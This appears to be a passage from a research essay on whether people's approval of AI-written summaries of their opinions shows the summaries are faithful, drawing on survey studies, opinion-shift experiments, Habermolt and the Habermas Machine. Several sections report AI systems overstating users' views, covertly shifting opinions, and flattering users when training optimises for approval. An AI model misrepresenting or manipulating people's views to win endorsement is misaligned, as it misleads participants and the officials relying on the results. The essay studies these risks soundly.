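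In 2010, Saris, Revilla and colleagues found that agree/disagree questions produced answers of much lower quality than questions with answer options specific to each item. More recently, methodologists showed people statements such as "I consider myself a leader" and asked either how far they agreed or how well each statement described them, from "not at all" to "completely". According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, the second scale lowered average scores on half of the positive items and produced fewer runs of identical answers, a common sign of satisficing (answering with little effort).

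Asking people to choose between alternatives instead of rating their agreement doesn't always work as expected. In Wessman's experiment, people who chose between alternatives gave answers more favourable to the proposals than people who rated their agreement. The scales were hard to compare, because four of the five options on the agree/disagree scale expressed some agreement, while the alternatives ran from one side of an issue to the other. UWSC, the University of Wisconsin's survey centre, calls the evidence for questions that offer alternatives more mixed than one might expect.

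Breaking a question into parts can reduce satisficing but may invite acquiescence. People endorse more items when they answer yes or no to each one than when they tick all that apply in a list. They may be thinking more carefully about each item, or they may just be inclined to say yes. Pew Research Center (2019) concluded from people's reports of being victims of crime that the separate questions were more accurate, but it presumed that higher figures were closer to the truth. If an operator split the resident's summary into four claims and she approved all four, the operator could not tell from her answers alone whether she had considered each claim or was just inclined to agree.

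### Saying yes to an AI's interpretation

Most of this evidence concerns statements that researchers wrote for everyone. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to a summary check. In July 2024, about 1,800 Americans answered questions in a chat window about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news source and their job. In one of three randomly assigned groups, a chatbot sorted each typed answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. For example, the chatbot might tell someone who had complained about grocery prices that it had interpreted the answer as being about the cost of living, then ask "Is that correct?" and show yes and no buttons.

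Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question into the same categories. They agreed with the chatbot less often than the respondents did.

| Question | Labels that respondents confirmed | Labels that coders agreed with | Minimum share of disputed labels that respondents confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% | 80% |
| State of the economy | 96% | 91% | 56% |
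| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% | 88% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% | 82% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For the reasons behind people's views of the economy, coders disputed 33 labels in every 100, but respondents rejected only 4. Even if all 4 were among the 33, respondents confirmed the other 29, or 88%. If the coders were right, the likelihood ratio of a confirmation was therefore at most about 1.1 for this question, and at most 1.8 for any of the five questions. These figures are rough because the coders saw only a sample of the answers.

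A label of a few words is hard to misread, so many of these people probably noticed what they were confirming. Barari and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of acquiescence. They also found that respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10–40% of answers. People seem to prefer a category that roughly fits over no category.

But some of the disputed labels were presumably right, because the coders had only a line of text to go on. Someone who types "the border" knows whether she is worried about immigration or drugs, but a coder has to guess. When respondents rejected a label, they often chose a similar one, so most of the errors were probably small. The chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and a current model should make fewer mistakes, though people may be just as ready to confirm the ones that remain.

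### Politeness to a machine

When a chatbot asks people to judge its own summary, they may praise it out of politeness. In two experiments from the 1990s, Nass and co-authors tested whether people are polite to computers in this way. In the first, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one across the room or elsewhere, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave ratings that were more positive and varied less. The second experiment found the same pattern in another 30 people, using computers with voices.

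These were small groups using much simpler machines, so the size of the effect with today's chatbots is unknown. If the effect persists, it affects nearly every system that asks for a rating inside the chat, including those of Geiecke and Jaravel. The reduced variation is as troubling as the higher scores, because it's hard to tell good summaries from bad ones when the ratings hardly vary.

On the other hand, people often say that they feel less judged by an AI. This was a recurring reason French voters gave Geiecke and Jaravel, just before the 2024 election, for preferring an AI interviewer. Feeling less judged should help them say what they think about immigration or the far right, but it may not make them more willing to correct a summary. A voter who would hide an unpopular opinion from a human interviewer may still have no trouble telling that person "no, I said taxes". Voters may also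 confide in a chatbot without correcting its mistakes.

People don't always open up more to a machine, either. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as a person, and found it more comforting, although most suspected that it was a chatbot. How an interviewer is introduced evidently affects what people tell it, but disclosing more to an interviewer is different from correcting it. To find out which interviewer people correct more readily, researchers would have to give them the same flawed summary from a human and from an AI. Barari and colleagues had no human interviewer for comparison, but their respondents knew they were talking to an AI and still confirmed most of the labels that coders disputed.

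### What automatic agreement does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose 30% of participants say yes without reading, and the rest are like the critical readers described earlier, who endorse 95% of faithful summaries and 20% of unfaithful ones. Of every 100 people who get a faithful summary, 30 endorse it without reading and 66.5 of the other 70 endorse it after reading, for a rate of 96.5%. For an unfaithful summary, the corresponding numbers are 30 and 14, for a rate of 44%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 2.2 (96.5 / 44). If 80% of all summaries are faithful, an endorsement raises the chance that a given one is faithful to 90% instead of 95%.

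Even if the other 70% of participants endorsed every faithful summary and rejected every unfaithful one, 30% of unfaithful summaries would still be endorsed. The endorsement rate for faithful summaries could therefore be at most 3.3 times the rate for unfaithful ones (100 / 30).

Objections, however, remain just as informative. Critical readers object to 80% of unfaithful summaries and 5% of faithful ones, so an objection is 16 times as likely when the summary is wrong. Including the participants who agree without reading lowers these rates to 56% and 3.5%, but the ratio is still 16 because those participants never object. An operator with many agreeable participants should therefore give approvals less weight but take each objection as seriously as before.

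### Fatigue

Most systems put the check at the end of the interview, when a person who was willing to correct a summary at the start may be too tired to bother. In Geiecke and Jaravel's chatbot interviews, participants give their rating after as many as 30 questions. Participants using the Habermas Machine go through two rounds of rating and ranking. A long text makes the problem worse, because a tired reader has more to check and more reason to skim.

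In a third group of the experiment by Barari and colleagues, the chatbot asked people to elaborate on their answers, and the average chat took six minutes instead of three. These people's ratings of ease, frustration and satisfaction were worse by less than a twentieth of the scale. The first request to elaborate also raised dropout by 2–3 percentage points, but later ones made no detectable difference. Perhaps the people who stayed got used to the requests, or those who disliked them most had already left.

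The evidence on yes/no confirmations is less clear. They did not affect how people rated the experience. In the group that received them, 88 people dropped out, compared with 43 in the group that received no follow-up questions. However, an analysis of each question found no increase in dropout attributable to the confirmations.

Fatigue didn't visibly increase agreement in this survey. Respondents confirmed 96% of labels on the first topic and 92% on the last. But they were confirming different things, and the survey lasted only a few minutes, so this is weak evidence about the end of a half-hour interview.

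Barari and colleagues point out that the most dissatisfied people may also leave before rating anything. A system's average score could therefore rise if it annoys its critics enough that they quit.

### People who never answer

In postal checks, most of the loss comes from people who don't reply. Birt and colleagues gave the 50 melanoma patients two weeks to reply and a researcher's contact details. Only 28 replied, and nobody used the contact details. The team acknowledges that finding out why people don't take part is difficult, and argues that after one reminder a researcher has to accept a person's decision to stop taking part.

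Suppose that 26 of the 28 people who replied agreed with everything and two disagreed with something. Agreement would be 93% among those who replied, 96% of all 50 if the researchers counted silence as agreement, and 52% of all 50 if they counted only an actual yes. The true figure depends on the views of the 22 who did not reply. They may have agreed, objected, felt too ill to read four pages, or set the envelope aside.

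Absences matter more when a check has few participants. Birt and colleagues describe a focus group check in a study of people with traumatic brain injury. Two of the seven participants didn't come, and readers can't tell from the published account which two, so they can't judge whether the most doubtful members of the group were absent.

### Habermolt's absent users

In these member checks, researchers at least treat a participant's failure to reply as a missing answer. Habermolt counts an agent's opinion unless the user intervenes. Its weekly email shows the user only one action to review. Each agent has about fifteen opinions, so a user who relied on the emails would need about fifteen weeks to see them all, even if the agent wrote nothing new.

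Users could revise their opinions, but Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 who had ever submitted one through an agent hosted on the platform had done so. They also report that 82% of opinions were never revised. The other 18% is a lot for eight people to have revised, and software may have made many of those revisions, since agents can update opinions on their scheduled runs.

The revision count doesn't show whether the agents misrepresented any of the other 83 users. If the agents misrepresented only the eight users who spoke up, silence would be excellent evidence that an agent had stated a user's opinion correctly. But if they misrepresented half of the users, at least 38 of those 46 people let the error stand, and silence would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how many users had actually read what their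 agents wrote.

Users' corrections suggest that there were problems with what their agents wrote. Low and colleagues examined 15 critiques that users sent to their agents in 12 separate exchanges. Some users softened absolute claims, for example by changing the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted the agent to acknowledge a second position alongside the one it had taken. One user responded to a passage of expert prose by writing, "I don't even know what this is saying."

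The overstatement may come partly from the agents' instructions, which require a clear position in the first sentence and forbid hedges such as "however". An agent that followed them could easily drop the resident's condition about the bus. The 15 critiques can't show how common such errors are, because about half came after a one-off email that pointed users to opinions hand-picked for a high risk of misrepresentation.

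In nine of the 12 exchanges, the user saved a new version, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand. The other three ended with no change. In one of these, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user gave up. Unless the user withdrew the opinion separately, it stayed in the deliberation and looked the same as an opinion the user was satisfied with.

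Revising one opinion doesn't correct earlier ones that contain the same mistake. The platform usually updates the agent's notes, which improves the agent's future writing, but the user has to find and fix each old opinion herself, so the more the agent does for her, the more work it takes to correct. Low and colleagues conclude that revising should take less effort, and that designers should above all reduce the need for it.

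### Short, paid and well-timed checks

An operator might reply that people answer carelessly when a survey is long, badly timed and full of strangers' statements, and that a short check on a paid participant's own words, right after the interview, avoids most of this. Good evidence supports parts of this reply. Barari and colleagues found that yes/no confirmations didn't make the experience worse, and they cite earlier research in which closed questions took less mental effort than open ones. A check inside the chat also gets an answer from nearly everyone who reaches it, a higher rate than any posted report can get. Better recruitment helps too, since the gap that Cruz and colleagues measured was less than half as large on the better panel.

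The case for paying participants is weaker. Cruz and colleagues note that money can give people a reason to lie about who they are to qualify for a survey. They also found that screening for attention didn't fully correct the problems with the Lucid sample. Wu's participants, who were paid through Prolific, still objected to only 9% of the swapped chatbot replies.

Short checks help more with fatigue than with agreeableness. The respondents who confirmed so many disputed labels had just typed their answers and had only a few words to check. They could finish the task by pressing "yes", but had to choose another category if they pressed "no". Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the two buttons with a list, with the chatbot's label as the suggested choice. This would make disagreeing about as easy as agreeing, although someone who wasn't reading would presumably leave the suggestion unchanged.

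## When the summary changes the view it describes

Suppose the resident reads in her summary that she values clean air, thinks of the vans idling outside her door, and decides that she does. The summary is accurate by the time she rates it, but the city would be recording its own chatbot's suggestion as her opinion.

If a summary changes a participant's view, making her more attentive or less polite wouldn't solve the problem, because she hasn't been careless. To detect the change, researchers have to compare people who saw a text with similar people who saw a different one or none. Most experiments of this kind have used tools that help people write down their opinions, not tools that summarise them.

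### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested how their text might continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it. For about half of these people, the researchers had secretly prompted the assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and for the others, that it is bad.

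Participants did most of the writing themselves, and only 11.5% of their sentences came whole from the assistant. Yet people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Haste could explain part of this difference, but opinions also differed in a survey afterwards, when 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much answers vary), which is a small effect, though a city would notice a ten-point difference in a consultation.

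Few participants noticed that the assistant favored one side. Only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people might have felt bound by their first answer. The random assignment shows that the assistants changed the average opinion, but not which individuals changed their minds. At the end, the researchers asked participants what they had believed before taking part, and their answers also differed according to the assistant they had used. This is a problem for a summary check, because the resident has to compare the text with what she thought while she was typing, and her memory of that may have changed too.

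A follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or after the task, didn't reduce the effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, which also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

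Reading the suggestions therefore seems to be enough to shift people's views somewhat. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that the assistant shifted views more than the same suggestions shown as static text. A finished summary is static text, so it probably has less influence than an assistant that makes suggestions while someone writes. Revising a values card in conversation with a chatbot, as in Moral Graph Elicitation, is closer to writing with an assistant.

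Jakesch and colleagues also deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias towards one side, to find out what was possible. An AI mediator shouldn't be designed that way, but it could still push people in one direction without anyone intending it, for example if its summaries drift towards the model's default opinion, as Low and colleagues suspect of Habermolt's agents.

### Attitudes after altered answers

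The choice blindness experiments come closer to a summary check, because participants read an account of their own views. In the 2010 Swedish election study, Hall and colleagues asked people to mark how they intended to vote on a 100-millimetre line, before and after showing them their political score. Those whose answers had been falsified moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the coalition that the false score favoured. The control group, whose scores were genuine, moved 1.7 millimetres.

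The more lopsided the false score, the more people tended to move. Only about 10% went from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. Of the participants who did not move at all, around half said they had a settled ideology or had always voted a certain way. They could accept the score and still disregard it because they had another basis for their choice. The resident has probably never had a settled position on car-free streets, so she may have less basis for disregarding a summary of her views.

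Hall and colleagues revealed the trick straight after the second question, so they couldn't tell how long the change would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They report results for 140 people in one experiment, at Lund University, and 232 in a second. Each participant rated 12 political statements on a tablet, then went over four of the answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants only read out their apparent position and confirmed it, while the other half also had to explain it. Participants could press a button to change any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

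Answers that the software had left alone hardly moved. Compared with these, the altered answers shifted 12–13 millimetres towards the false position within minutes, and 5–7 millimetres of that shift remained a week later. These averages include the alterations that participants corrected, and in those cases their views hardly changed.

| Share of answers on the other side of the midpoint from the original | A few minutes later | About a week later |
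|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted, first experiment | 73% | 41% |
| Altered and accepted, second experiment | 67% | 47% |
| Not altered, first experiment | 11% | 12% |
| Not altered, second experiment | 13% | 17% |

The table slightly overstates the effect of the alterations, because participants were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been unsure of the original, and an uncertain opinion may change anyway. The averages in millimetres avoid this problem because the software chose at random which answers to alter.

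Explaining a false answer made the change larger. With both experiments combined, people who accepted an alteration shifted their answers by about 20 millimetres if they had only confirmed it and about 30 if they had also given reasons. The time they spent talking made no detectable difference.

Any interviewer that paraphrases as it goes along risks changing the view it will later summarize. Suppose a resident hasn't mentioned clean air, but halfway through the interview the chatbot tells her, "So clean air matters to you. What makes it important?" She may answer that her mother has a bad chest. The chatbot can then write in its final summary that she cares about clean air because of her mother, and anyone who compares the summary with the chat log will find that reason in her own words. An auditor would catch the problem only by checking who mentioned clean air first.

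### Interviews that change the answers

An interviewer can also change people's answers without misstating anything. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,243 Americans in December 2024. They asked participants whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. After each answer, an AI briefly interviewed some participants about their reasons. The researchers had told it to ask no leading questions and no more than three follow-ups. Others got a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", and a third group got no follow-up. Everyone answered both original questions again later in the survey.

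The share of people who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs after the AI interview than with no follow-up. With the fixed question, it was 6 points higher on immigration and 3 points higher on tariffs, though the tariff difference could be due to chance. Answers also became more extreme after the AI interview, but by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

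Another group did the interview before giving their first rating. They were about a third of a point more favourable to letting immigrants stay than people who gave their rating first, but their answers on tariffs were no different. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have no clear way to tell whether someone's "true" attitude is the answer they give off the top of their head or the one they give after talking it through.

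*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, examines whether such changes are a sign of steering. In the study, 1,173 Americans read a neutral briefing on a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated how much they agreed with the policy. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All participants then rated the policy again, discussed it in groups of three, and gave a final rating.

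After the chatbot, 30.1% of people changed their rating, compared with 23.0% after writing alone and 17.4% after the video, which had nothing to do with the policy. More than half of the changes that followed the chatbot might therefore have happened without the chatbot. Some people pick a neighbouring number when they give a rating the second time.

By the end of the group discussion, opinions had moved about the same distance and in the same direction in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, though they say that a change after reflection could in principle reflect either careful thought or undesirable influence. The chatbot may have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway, but the discussion may also have undone some steering. The resident rates her summary straight after the interview,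 without discussing it with neighbours, so the ratings from before the discussion are the better guide to her situation.

Neither experiment showed people a summary of their views. An interview can evidently change someone's mind before any summary exists, and a faithful summary will then describe the new view. To judge whether a summary changed the view it describes, an operator first has to decide whether it should capture what people thought before the interview or after it.

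### Whether the view existed before the question

Some political scientists doubt that people arrive with a finished view. Strandberg and colleagues cite Philip Converse and John Zaller for the idea that people may construct political attitudes in the moment. On Zaller's account, as Austin and colleagues describe it, people answer a survey question from whichever considerations are most recent and easiest to recall. The resident has thoughts about the bus, the vans, her mother and perhaps the air, and her answer depends on which of them the question brings to mind. If so, she had no earlier opinion of the plan for the summary to distort, and a good summary helps her put together what matters to her.

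Geiecke and Jaravel write that follow-up questions may help people refine and clarify their thoughts. Their interviewees were also more confident in their answers than people who typed into text boxes.

The most direct support comes from people who compared an AI's account of their opinion with one they had written themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political proposals such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI then wrote its own paragraph from either the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants edited it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. In 63% of cases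 they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

The opposing view is that such approval partly measures the model's influence. Röttger and colleagues had about 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. These readers rated the writers' political opinions 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions, on a 100-point scale, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they didn't want an AI to make them seem more extreme, but they approved the paragraphs anyway. In a second study, pop-up warnings about this effect changed neither how often people edited nor which version they preferred.

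The writers' own paragraphs may be a poor standard, because someone who writes haltingly can sound less sure than she is. This would fit fairly well with the finding that writers who sounded least confident in their own words gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence from the AI, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. But the same pattern would appear if the AI made everyone sound alike, and the readers did find the AI paragraphs more similar to one another on most measures.

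Participants' confidence in a view doesn't show that they held it beforehand either. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment in which Janis and King had people argue aloud for estimates about the future, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. The speakers moved towards the estimates they had argued for and became more confident in them. Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewees may have been more confident because the conversation helped them see what they thought, or because they had just spent half an hour defending it.

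Neither account fits every opinion. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades, and their own participants gave similar answers a week apart when nobody had tampered with those answers. Someone who first heard of a street plan last month is much more likely to form an opinion of it during the interview.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. One is whether the summary helped the resident work out what she thinks, and the other is whether it reports what she thought beforehand. Which one matters depends on what the city claims. If the city says that residents came forward with worries about air quality, it needs to know what they thought beforehand. If it says only that residents have these worries after thinking it over, the change in their views is acceptable, provided that an equally good summary with a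 different emphasis wouldn't have led them to a different view.

### Testing with delay, counterargument and a rival wording

The city could test this by asking residents again a week later what matters to them about the street, without showing them the summary. If hardly anyone who first read about clean air in a summary still mentions it, it was a passing thought. If many still do, the result is harder to interpret, because a view that lasts a week may still have come from the summary. The Swedish students' shifts began when software moved a mark on a screen, and after a week they had shrunk but not disappeared.

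A counterargument tests whether people have their own reasons for a view. The city could tell residents that closing the street would send the traffic past the school on the next one, so the neighbourhood's air would be no cleaner overall. Some people would give up the point and others would defend it. Neither response means much on its own, since a good argument can change a view that someone has held for years, and people can become attached to a false answer by explaining it. But if residents who first saw the point about clean air in a summary give it up much more readily than those who raised it unprompted, they probably adopted it without having reasons of their own.

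The most informative of these tests compares two summaries of the same conversation that are equally well written and differ in one added claim. For example, the model could write in one that the resident values clean air, and in the other that she wants local shops to do well. The city would show each resident one of the two at random and ask everyone a week later to list their concerns. If the summaries had only given people words for concerns they already had, the two groups should mention each concern about equally often. If people tend to mention the concern they read about, the difference between the groups is the effect of the summary.

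Jakesch and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, and the views of their two groups moved apart. Adding a third group that sees no summary would show how much people's answers change anyway, as they did after Li and colleagues' video. Asking each resident to choose between the two versions would be quicker, but it would mainly show which one she preferred.

Suppose that 20% of residents who saw no summary later mention clean air, compared with 35% of those whose summary added it. The addition raised the figure by 15 points, so of every 35 people who mention clean air after reading about it, about 15 do so because of the summary. These tests measure how much a system influences people overall, but they can't show whether it influenced any particular person's endorsement. A few hundred participants might be enough to detect a large effect, and the city could run the test before starting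 the consultation.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a different standard, which is whether an AI changes opinions in the way that good public discussion does. The standard comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and answers the same survey before and after. The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from such polls. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with one of six AI models, and the others talked to a model about travel.

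The proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, but not after the conversations about travel. Opinions became more alike in the polls but slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group.

This is a reasonable way to look for harmful influence, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could reach similar results by a different process. But this method can't show whether a summary is faithful. A chatbot might change residents' views exactly as a well-run assembly would, and its summaries would still misreport what they thought at the start.

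### Training a model on endorsement

So far, the influence has been a side effect, but training can reward it if a developer uses participants' endorsements to improve the model. A common method is to collect ratings, train a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and adjust the first model to write more of what the reward model scores highly. The developer can also use the predictions to choose among several drafts, as the Habermas Machine does.

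The score records only whether people said yes to a summary of their views. A resident may say yes because the summary matches what she already thought, or because reading it changed her mind. Training reinforces whatever produced the yes, so it rewards both kinds of summary equally.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of summary equally often. Plain ones stick to what people said, and 85% of readers endorse them. Fuller ones add an attractive reason, and 92% of readers endorse them, some because they have come to agree with the reason. The average endorsement rate is 88.5%. If training leads the model to write the fuller kind nine times out of ten, the average rises to 91.3%, but the system is worse because the share of summaries with nothing added falls from 50% to 10%.

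The outcome reverses if readers object to additions. If only 60% endorsed the fuller summaries, the same training would favour the plain ones and make the system more faithful. There is some encouraging evidence from the Habermas Machine, which was trained partly on participants' ratings, since groups ranked its statements higher when it had received their critiques.

Röttger and colleagues provide evidence on the other side, from an attempt to make AI paragraphs less extreme. They first added an instruction to preserve the writer's position, which made no reliable difference. They then trained reward models on the readers' judgements and used them to pick which of several drafts was likely to sound closest to the writer's position. This reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, but it also lowered the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% to 48.8%.

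A developer who compared the two versions by how many writers preferred them would have kept the one that exaggerated more. But the writers may not have been attracted by the exaggeration itself, because the more moderate drafts also made them sound less clear, less confident and less knowledgeable. Readers' impressions of these qualities tend to go together, though a better method might separate them. Röttger and colleagues also selected drafts for accuracy and saw approval fall, which is different from training for approval and measuring the effect on accuracy. They do think the exaggeration most likely comes from earlier training for approval, in which developers optimised the models to produce answers that human raters favour.

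People may also be poor judges of a text that agrees with them. The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models that flattered them "objective" or "fair". If the residents who rate summaries respond the same way, training on their ratings will favour summaries that make their opinions sound right, and the residents will call those summaries accurate.

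## From individual endorsement to a text adopted for a group

The resident knows better than anyone whether a four-sentence summary of her views is right. She is much less able to judge a paragraph about what the residents of her street think, because most of it concerns people whose conversations with the chatbot she hasn't read. If two hundred residents endorse that paragraph, each has compared it only with their own views, but the city will cite their endorsements as evidence about all of them.

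### What one participant can check

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a predecessor of the Habermas Machine and gives an example in which three people in Britain said whether they would lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel and kills people. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The model's statement for the group opens with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", then calls for stricter enforcement near schools and for teaching drivers about fuel and pollution.

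The participant who was worried about pollution could ask whether this statement includes her view, whether she can accept it, and whether it is fair to everyone. It keeps some of her reasons, but uses them to argue for driver education and drops her answer to the question. She can quite possibly accept it, since she may well favour driver education too. She can't tell whether it is fair to everyone without reading the other opinions. If she read them, she would find that two of the three people had asked for some limits to come down. From the statement alone, each of those two could easily conclude that the others had outvoted them.

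The Habermas Machine's agreement question is the closest to a measure of whether participants can accept a statement. Participants don't see what the others wrote, so they have little basis for judging whether the statement is fair to the rest of the group.

Suppose 12 of the 200 residents depend on the bus and the city's paragraph ignores them. The other 188 would probably endorse it as readily as one that included the bus, so their endorsements provide almost no evidence about whether the paragraph is fair to bus users. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 12. If 95% of people endorse a paragraph that includes their view and 50% endorse one that doesn't, leaving out the bus users lowers the overall endorsement rate only from 95% to 92%.

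Outside checkers have trouble with large groups too. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues note that a statement combining 1,000 opinions is already hard to evaluate, partly because it is hard to tell whether the model made some of them up. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. People could inspect the statements at each level, which should make errors easier to find. But if one person at every table needs the bus stop, that need could be left out of all 100 table statements and never reach the next level, even though 100 people share it.

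### Adoption rules

Someone also has to decide when a group's ratings are good enough to adopt a statement. Suppose five neighbours rate two statements from 1 to 7. Statement A supports closing the street without mentioning the bus, and gets ratings of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1. Statement B supports closing the street if the bus stop stays, and everyone gives it a 5. Both average 5, so an operator who publishes only the average hides that one neighbour rejects statement A completely.

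| Rule | Which statement wins | What happens to the neighbour who gave A a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | Neither, they tie | The other four each like A one point better than B, which cancels out her objection |
| Majority vote | A, by four to one | She loses, however strongly she objects |
| Ranked vote | A, by four to one | She loses here, but with more statements her lower rankings could decide between the others' favourites |
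| At least 4 from everyone | B | She can block A |
| Majority vote with recorded dissent | A, with her objection printed beside it | She loses, but readers learn that she objected and why |

The Habermas Machine uses a ranked vote. The Schulze method, one that Tessler and colleagues mention, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every rival wins. Four neighbours who share a favourite will therefore always get it. Tessler and colleagues see a problem with averaging ratings, because it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and gives people a reason to exaggerate. Requiring a minimum rating from everyone is even easier to exploit, because one person can block a statement by rating it 1.

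Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers the range between the mean and the lowest rating. If u₁ to uₙ are the ratings that a model predicts for n people, the group's score is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much weight low ratings get. At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean, and both of the neighbours' statements score 5. At α = 1, it gives the nth root of the product of the ratings, so A scores 4.2 and B still scores 5. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest rating, which is 1 for A.

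The choice of rule matters greatly in this example, but when Bakker and colleagues tried different values of α with real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating. They point out that selecting statements by the mean had already raised the lowest rating. Another possible reason is that the rule could only choose among 16 drafts by the same model. A voting rule can't add a point that every draft omits, such as the bus in this example.

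Requiring everyone's agreement would often leave a group with no statement. In about half of the rounds in this study, participants started out on both sides of the question. In 40.8% of those rounds, the model wrote at least one statement that everyone agreed with at least somewhat. The rest would have ended without a text. A newer model might do better, but the easiest way to get everyone to agree somewhat is to write something vague.

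Recording dissent avoids this problem, because the text doesn't have to claim that everyone agrees. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would give the group an agenda for its next discussion. Pol.is goes further. Low and colleagues explain that it uses votes on short comments to map where people disagree, instead of writing one statement for everyone. A reader of the map can see that the bus users exist, but still has to work out what the residents could jointly accept.

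### Leaving people out on purpose

Bakker and colleagues also ran something close to a test with planted omissions. For some statements, they secretly withheld one or two of the five participants' opinions from the model, then had all five participants rate the result. Participants whose opinions were withheld agreed with the statement 0.47 points less on a seven-point scale than those whose opinions were included, but the two groups rated its quality about the same.

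So participants' agreement depends on whether the model has seen their opinion. But if one person in five agrees half a point less, the group's average falls by less than a tenth of a point, too little for an operator to notice. The small drop in individual agreement doesn't prove that people overlook omissions. Participants often agreed with one another, so a statement written without someone's opinion may still have expressed it. Agreement would probably have dropped more for a person with an unusual view.

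### Minority views in the Habermas Machine's statements

In their original study of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight minority opinions had in its statements. As in the comparison of Habermolt's opinions, they converted each text into a list of numbers. For each question, they found the direction in these numbers that separates agreement from disagreement, and scored every opinion and group statement along it. They estimated what mixture of the majority's and minority's scores would produce the group statement's score.

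Participants disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 rounds, and the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the statements before the critiques, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 afterwards. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to appeal to the majority, the minority then criticises it, and the revision moves towards the minority's view. This is encouraging, because the voting rule gives a minority little protection.

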